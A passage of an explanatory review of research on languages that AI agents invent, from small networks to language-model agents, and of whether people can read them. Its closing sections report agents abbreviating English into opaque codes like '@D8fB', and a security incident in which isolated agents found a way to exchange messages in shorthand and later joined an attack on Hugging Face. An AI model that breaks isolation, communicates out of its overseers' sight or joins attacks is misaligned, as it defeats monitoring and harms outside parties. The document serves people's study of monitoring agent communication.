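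In another test, the researchers checked which photographs with a single kind of object got the same message. For 67 per cent of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one broad group, such as animals, but only 23 per cent of messages had more than nine-tenths of their photographs in one group. Many messages therefore worked as rough labels for a type of picture.

The evidence on whether structure helps translation is mixed. Translations shared more words with human captions when each message corresponded more closely to a concept, as measured by adjusted mutual information, which treats every message as an indivisible label. Languages with higher topographic similarity also scored better on one measure of translation. But languages with higher positional or bag-of-symbols disentanglement, in which each position or symbol mostly encodes one attribute, had worse translations.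 Levy and colleagues suggest that such messages may contain more detail, which makes them harder to translate. They translated only three languages from each game, so these correlations are weak evidence.

Their experiment also left little room for compositionality to help, because between 93 and 99 per cent of the test messages had already appeared in training. The translator rarely faced a new combination of symbols and could do fairly well by learning what each common message meant as a whole. This may be why, contrary to the researchers' expectations, languages from the same-category game, in which agents used the smallest share of their vocabulary, were easier to translate than those from the same-group game, in which they used the largest.

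This method requires the least knowledge of what individual messages are about, but the captions supply a lot of knowledge about the agents' world because they describe the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. An analyst would have no such captions for agents that communicated about something people had never written about. The translator also has to learn each language separately, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. When the researchers repeated the same game, each pair of agents developed its own language, and how well the translator did with a particular picture in one language was unrelated to how well it did with the same picture in another.

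### A map that people could read

In the studies above, the readers were programs or the researchers themselves. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, instead asked 253 people to interpret agents' messages. Each message was a single symbol, with no parts to combine. People could read the messages because symbols with similar meanings lay close together on a map.

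Symbols in most emergent languages have no such distances between them. The symbol 7 is no closer to 8 than to 20, so its meaning gives no clue to the meaning of 8. Tucker and colleagues instead let agents learn a position for each symbol, in this case a point on a plane. The agents described small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The receiver got the symbol's position with random noise added and had to choose between two photographs.

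The agents earned 1 point for a correct choice, 0.75 for confusing two animals (such as a cat and a dog) or two vehicles, and nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle. Since noise makes nearby symbols easy to confuse, agents did best by placing the symbols for animals near one another and far from those for vehicles.

In the test with people, each participant saw a map showing eight of the ten symbols with English labels and one of the other two without a label. Participants then saw two photographs, one of an animal and one of a vehicle, matching the two missing labels, and chose the one they thought the unlabeled symbol referred to. Guessing would be right half the time. A comparison group saw a map of English words, made by reducing the output of an existing language model to two dimensions.

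| Map | Participants | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, run 1 | 36 | 294 | 49% |
| Agents, run 2 | 47 | 301 | 76% |
| Agents, run 3 | 39 | 296 | 70% |
| Agents, run 4 | 38 | 300 | 79% |
| Agents, run 5 | 38 | 305 | 74% |
| English words | 55 | 597 | 66% |

The five runs averaged 70 per cent, well above guessing, but the advantage over the map of English words was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.073). In the first run, training failed and the animals and vehicles did not separate. Without that run, the average rises to 75 per cent and the difference becomes highly significant. Excluding it is reasonable for judging whether a well-organised map helps people, but not for judging how reliably the method produces one. The significance tests also treat all 2,093 answers as independent, although each person gave about eight on average, so they probably overstate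 the certainty of the results.

This is direct evidence that people can interpret messages they haven't seen before. Tucker and colleagues believe they were the first to show this with new symbols. They contrast their work with an earlier experiment by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, in which people saw a symbol with an English label, such as "dolphin", and worked out that it referred to a photograph of water.

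But the question was easy. The choice was always between an animal and a vehicle, so participants only had to see which group the unlabelled symbol was closer to. They didn't have to tell a frog from a horse, which might not have been possible from position alone. The researchers had also built the distinction between animals and vehicles into the rewards. Agents with different rewards might have arranged their symbols in groups that made no sense to people.

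Tucker and colleagues also tested whether people could describe photographs to agents acting as receivers. They fixed the positions of the symbols in advance using the language model's map of English words, and gave the agents 100 examples of photographs with the right symbols. Receivers chose correctly 70 per cent of the time from people's descriptions of familiar kinds of object, but only 56 per cent for kinds absent from training, where guessing would give 50.

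Someone who knows the parts of a compositional code such as Language 1 can work out that BD means a blue square and nothing else. A map is less precise, so a reader who sees an unlabelled symbol between "dog" and "deer" can tell that it probably means an animal, but not which one. However, a reader using the map doesn't have to discover any rule or work out where one word ends and the next begins.

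## Language-model agents that develop their own codes

In more recent experiments, the agents are language models, which know English and many other human languages before they send their first message.

Experiments with language-model agents can show which codes the agents settle on and whether people can understand them, but not how structure arises from nothing. An agent that uses one symbol for colour and another for shape may simply be following English.

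Researchers usually keep a language model's weights fixed, or "frozen", so an agent can adapt only through the text in its prompt, such as its instructions, a record of earlier rounds and any notes it has made. Part of the code may therefore exist in plain English, as it never did with the small networks.

### Using and passing on an artificial language

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2025) had two language models learn the labels of a holistic language and then use them repeatedly in a referential game. The labels gradually gained some structure, and the models could communicate with them. The researchers also passed the languages on to new learners, as in the iterated-learning experiments with people. This made the languages easier to learn, but some developed what the researchers call degenerate vocabularies, unlike the vocabularies people produce.

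Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, give two details that help interpret these results. First, both players were copies of one model, Llama-3-70B, and many objects ended up with the same message. People who had to communicate as well as pass on a language kept their labels distinct, so the same pressures affected the models somewhat differently. Second, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used topographic similarity to choose which vocabularies survived each generation. Some of the structure in later generations may therefore come from the researchers' selection rather than the models' own tendencies.

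In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven and other colleagues then added people to the game, comparing pairs of people, pairs of models, and mixed pairs of one person and one model. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The model pairs' languages differed subtly from the human pairs' languages, and the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones.

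This suggests that a person who takes part from the start can pull the language towards something people find natural, which is encouraging for anyone who wants readable codes. But the person in a mixed pair helped to make the language and learned it by using it. Someone who reads the messages afterwards has a much harder task, like the new receivers that had to learn a code small networks had already developed.

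### Good coordination with little structure

Agents that start without a shared language have to remember what they have agreed. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested how the form of that memory affects the code. Both agents were GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The eight objects were each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, the receiver had to pick the target from four of these objects, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Both agents then found out which object had been the target.

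Every agent could see its last 20 rounds. Some agents also had one of four kinds of longer-lasting memory:

- a private notebook of up to 150 words, which the agent rewrote after every round
- a private list with ten slots, in which the agent could change one entry per round
- the same list, plus a short note for general rules about the language
- a public board, on which the game itself recorded which messages had worked for which objects

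In the first experiment, messages had three positions and three possible symbols, which allowed 27 messages. The researchers ran each version three times.

| Memory | Accuracy, rounds 1–50 | Accuracy, rounds 151–200 | Topographic similarity at the end | Objects that shared a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public board | 72% | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Last 20 rounds only | 40% | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Notebook | 55% | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
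| List | 39% | 53% | 0.18 | 63% |
| List and general note | 50% | 46% | 0.12 | 46% |

The agents with the list developed a clear pattern sooner than any others. By round 50, the first symbol in their messages matched the object's colour with 96 per cent consistency. Yet they ended with an accuracy of only 53 per cent. A receiver that learned only the colour from each message would be right about 49 per cent of the time if the four candidates were all different. Talebirad and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to old and contradictory entries piling up in the list.

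The general note was supposed to help agents record rules such as "position 1 encodes color", but by about round 30 it had turned into reminders to reuse codes that worked, which the agents' instructions already required. It stayed that way.

The most successful agents, those with the public board, looked up each object in a table, and their messages had no measurable structure. The agents that saw only recent rounds had the highest topographic similarity, but three-quarters of their objects shared a message with another object. Their receivers could often work out the answer by elimination, because only one of the objects a message could mean was among the candidates. An outsider who saw such a message without the candidates could not tell which object it meant.

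Talebirad and colleagues then varied the number of possible messages. The table gives averages of eight runs for the smallest number and three runs for the others.

| Possible messages | Accuracy, notebook | Topographic similarity, notebook | Accuracy, last 20 rounds only | Topographic similarity, last 20 rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 0.16 | 54% | 0.20 |
| 25 | 87% | 0.10 | 75% | 0.38 |
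| 64 | 76% | 0.26 | 58% | 0.25 |

Eight messages are just enough for eight objects, but the agents did badly with so few. If they gave two objects the same message early on, they had only one unused message to fix the mistake with, and both agents had to find it. Small networks had similar trouble when Kuciński and colleagues gave them no spare messages. With 25 messages, the agents with notebooks did best of all, although their codes were still nearly unstructured. Seeing more past rounds did not make up for lacking a notebook. With 64 messages, agents without one got 52 per cent right whether they saw 20 rounds or 40, while in a single run a pair with notebooks got 94 per cent right after seeing only ten.

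Most pairs used holistic codes, even though the model had been trained on plenty of compositional languages. The set-up probably encouraged this. The instructions told the sender to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different objects, and didn't mention parts. A compositional code also had little advantage in so small a world, since it needs six words (two for each attribute) and a holistic one needs only eight.

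One sender worked out a code with parts and recorded it in its notebook. A meant red, B small, C blue, D circle and E square. It also wrote, "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." Anyone who reads these notes can interpret the sender's messages, though they may have to see the candidates to know the size. The receiver never discovered the system. It kept a list of whole messages and still chose correctly 88 per cent of the time. So a language can be compositional for the sender but holistic for the receiver, and this difference can't be detected from accuracy in the game.

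Notebooks weren't always a reliable guide either, because some senders kept changing what their messages meant. A reader who had learned such a code by round 100 would misread it later. These results come from one small model and few runs, and Talebirad and colleagues describe them as indicative rather than conclusive.

### Codes that agents write into their instructions

Anand and colleagues used a much larger world and gave the agents a way to improve their own instructions. They paired two different models, GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver, in case copies of one model found it easy to guess each other's habits. From time to time a third model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read one agent's record of play and drafted new instructions for it, and a program kept the drafts that scored well. This process ran separately for each agent, and the two sides shared only the messages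 and whether each round had succeeded.

Each object was a string of four letters, such as "zjvx", drawn from a set of eight letters, which gave 4,096 possible objects. Messages had 12 symbols, each either g or m. The receiver chose among eight candidates, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. But a receiver can do much better without knowing what any symbol means. If each letter has its own block of three symbols and the first two blocks are identical, the object must begin with a double letter, and the receiver can rule out the candidates that don't. Anand and colleagues calculated that this method alone would give 59 per cent accuracy, so they used that as the baseline.

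They tested the agents on 99 objects that had never come up before:

| Instructions | Tested without a record of past rounds | Tested with the last 19 rounds in view |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Rewritten by agents that had no record | 45% | Not tested |
| Rewritten by agents that had a record | 91% | 89% |

The best pair did just as well when the researchers removed the record of past rounds, so its instructions must have contained the code. And they did, in a form that anyone can read:

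| Letter | b | z | n | v | k | j | q | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | ggg | ggm | gmg | gmm | mgg | mgm | mmg | mmm |

The message for "zjvx" is therefore "ggm mgm gmm mmm", without the spaces. A person with these eight entries can decode a message about any of the 4,096 objects. For example, "gggmgmgggggm" splits into ggg, mgm, ggg and ggm, which spells "bjbz".

This code is as compositional as Language 1, but its topographic similarity is low because replacing one letter can change one, two or three symbols, depending on the letters. The sender's actual messages scored 0.47, and even a perfect version of the code would score only 0.50 on the same objects. A reader who relied on the score alone would think the language was half regular.

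The table also suggests that much of the code's structure came from what the models already knew. If g is 0 and m is 1, the blocks are the binary numbers from 0 to 7, assigned to the letters in the order in which the sender's instructions listed them. A small network trained from scratch would have no reason to count in binary or to follow that order. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish how much of the structure came from the models' prior knowledge.

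Written instructions for a code can be wrong. In the receiver's version, the third model mistakenly warned that the table had been wrong at least once. Its example was "mmmmgmgggmgg", which meant "xjbk", but the table does give "xjbk" for that message (mmm, mgm, ggg, mgg). An auditor who believed the warning would trust a correct table less than they should. It is safer to check such descriptions against the messages, as Lipinski and colleagues checked their dictionaries by sending messages to the receiver.

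### A rule without words

In a second game, Anand and colleagues ruled out codes that use a separate block of symbols for each letter. Each object had three letters, each with six possible values, and each message had eight binary symbols. Separate blocks would need three symbols per letter, or nine in all. But eight symbols allow 256 messages, enough to give each of the 216 objects its own.

The successful pairs used arithmetic. Their code gives each letter a number: x is 0, z is 1, j is 2, k is 3, q is 4 and b is 5. The sender treats the object as a number in base 6, then writes that number in binary, with p for 0 and w for 1. For "kbq":

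3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

In binary, 142 is 10001110, so the message is "wpppwwwp". To decode it, a reader turns the message back into 142 and divides by 36, which gives 3 with 34 left over. Dividing 34 by 6 gives 5 with 4 left over. The digits 3, 5 and 4 spell "kbq".

No part of the message stands for "k". Changing only the first letter, to make "jbq", changes the number to 106 and the message to "pwwpwpwp", which differs in four of its eight places. Someone looking for words would find only loose associations, much as with Perkins's mixed code. Even a perfect version of this code has a topographic similarity of 0.18.

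The agents had great difficulty with it too. With the method that had worked in the first game, they got 11 per cent of new objects right, where guessing would give 5 per cent. The receiver could apply the rule but had trouble working it out from examples. It got 97 per cent right when the researchers put the sender's rule into its prompt, compared with 6 per cent without it. Because the receiver was usually wrong, the 19 rounds it could see contained only about one correct answer on average.

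Anand and colleagues calculated how many correct examples it would take to identify the rule. For someone who already suspected a code of this type, three examples left only one possible rule in 69 per cent of simulated cases. A human analyst who suspected the right type of code could therefore crack it very quickly, but thousands of messages might not be enough for one who didn't.

The researchers changed the setup by penalising the sender for using one message for two objects, letting the receiver see its past successes for longer, and finishing the sender's instructions before starting on the receiver's. Even with the penalty, the sender settled on the arithmetic rule in only four of seven attempts. In one failure it had the right rule but gave it up, because the receiver hadn't yet learned it and every round scored zero. The new instructions included the explanation that "the partner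 cannot independently reinvent this arithmetic".

Once a sender had settled, the outcome depended on which model rewrote the receiver's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 found the whole rule in one of ten runs, with 88 per cent accuracy on new objects in that run and an average of 14 per cent in the other nine. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all four of its runs, averaging 87 per cent.

One of the failed receivers made a mistake that a human reader would probably make too. It assumed that the message consisted of words, with three symbols for the first letter, three for the second and two for the third. Using its table, it would decode "wpppwwwp" as starting with "qk" instead of "kb". The receiver in the full run had instructions that set out the correct arithmetic step by step in English. The same code can therefore be nearly impossible to read from the messages but easy to read from the prompts,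 if the person monitoring the agents has access to them.

### From English to "@D8fB"

In all of these games, the researchers prevented the agents from using English. Agents at work usually start with English but may have reasons to depart from it, such as being asked to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told GPT agents to develop an efficient language for describing pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, these agents identified flags 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents that used ordinary language. The efficient language included invented words at every length of description, while agents using ordinary language invented words only when they had to describe a picture in a single word.

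Agents can also abandon English without being asked to. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for studying how groups of language models change the way they communicate. One of the researchers is Simon Kirby, who led the iterated-learning experiments with people.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), an account of the project by three of the researchers, describes their main scenario, a medical emergency. A cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours, has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, so they call a doctor, who can't see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the effects of each treatment, and the doctor has to say what to do next. If they take too long to communicate, the Veyru gets worse. The agents face the task repeatedly,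 and between rounds they have a "postmortem", in which they can discuss what happened and agree on conventions. The researchers also saw agents develop a language in another scenario, a game called Spot the Differences.

The agents began in plain English. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an instruction that started as a full sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" after several rounds. The other agent understood and followed it. The agents had not been told to encode their messages and had no one to hide them from.

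New languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to be efficient, had a postmortem in which to settle conventions, and ran on a strong underlying model. The need for a strong model fits the other experiments. Talebirad and colleagues' small model mostly produced lookup tables, and the success of Anand and colleagues' receivers depended heavily on which model rewrote their instructions. The agents in those two studies had no postmortem, so they could work out a convention only by trial and error. Agents that discuss the last round have a big advantage because they can presumably just propose one.

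Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the new languages were compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning agents could build new words from existing pieces, as English speakers do when they add "-ness" to an adjective. They also found the languages "incomprehensible to humans".

### Why a compositional code can be opaque

These two findings are compatible. Suppose that in a code for the same emergency, each message names one of the six sides of the cube, a number of seconds from one to nine, and one of five colours to wait for. "T4r" means "press the top for four seconds, or until it turns red". An agent that knows the symbols will understand "L2g" the first time it appears. A person who sees only "T4r" can't tell that it is about pressing anything, because every message in this code is about pressing and so none of them mentions it.

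Readers can't work out what the parts of a message mean from its compositional structure alone. Even in Language 1, nobody could guess that AC means a red circle. Pressure to be brief also makes the parts harder to find. A string like "@D8fB" has no syllables or hyphens to separate its parts, so a reader can't tell whether there are five parts or two, or whether the capital letters matter. An efficient code also leaves out whatever the other agent can infer from the situation, so an outsider may need to know the situation to understand the message.

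It is also hard to tell a new language from abbreviated English. "@D8fB" might be built from units that the agents invented, or each piece might stand for an English word. Reusable parts don't settle the matter, because abbreviated English would have them too. Better evidence would be a distinction that the agents make consistently and English doesn't, or a way of combining pieces that doesn't follow English word order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did find that the languages differed from what one would expect given the models' knowledge of English. A person would need only a key to read abbreviated English, but reading a new language may also require learning categories for which English has no word.

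In either case, there may be a record of what the code means. GlossoGen records everything that happens, so if agents agree on a convention in plain English during a postmortem, people can look up its meaning in that discussion. But the discussion covers only what the agents talked about. They can also extend a convention during the task, and new agents can learn the language without attending any of the discussions.

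Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers could learn an existing language just from seeing it in use, and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models could also learn the language this way, although they couldn't have invented it. A code that begins among a few strong agents could therefore spread to many others. The researchers see this as a sign that language models, like people, are capable of cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned.

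Schmidt Sciences connects the experiments with a recent security incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to share messages and developed their own shorthand. Anand and colleagues report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. People who monitor agents rely heavily on reading what the agents write, but nobody could read that many messages in time to intervene, even if they were in English. They would need software that could interpret the shorthand.

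Weaker models learn these languages easily, which might help people read them. If a model can learn a code by watching agents use it, people could train one to translate the agents' conversations. They would still have to check the translations, which could be fluent but wrong, like some of those from Levy and colleagues' translator.
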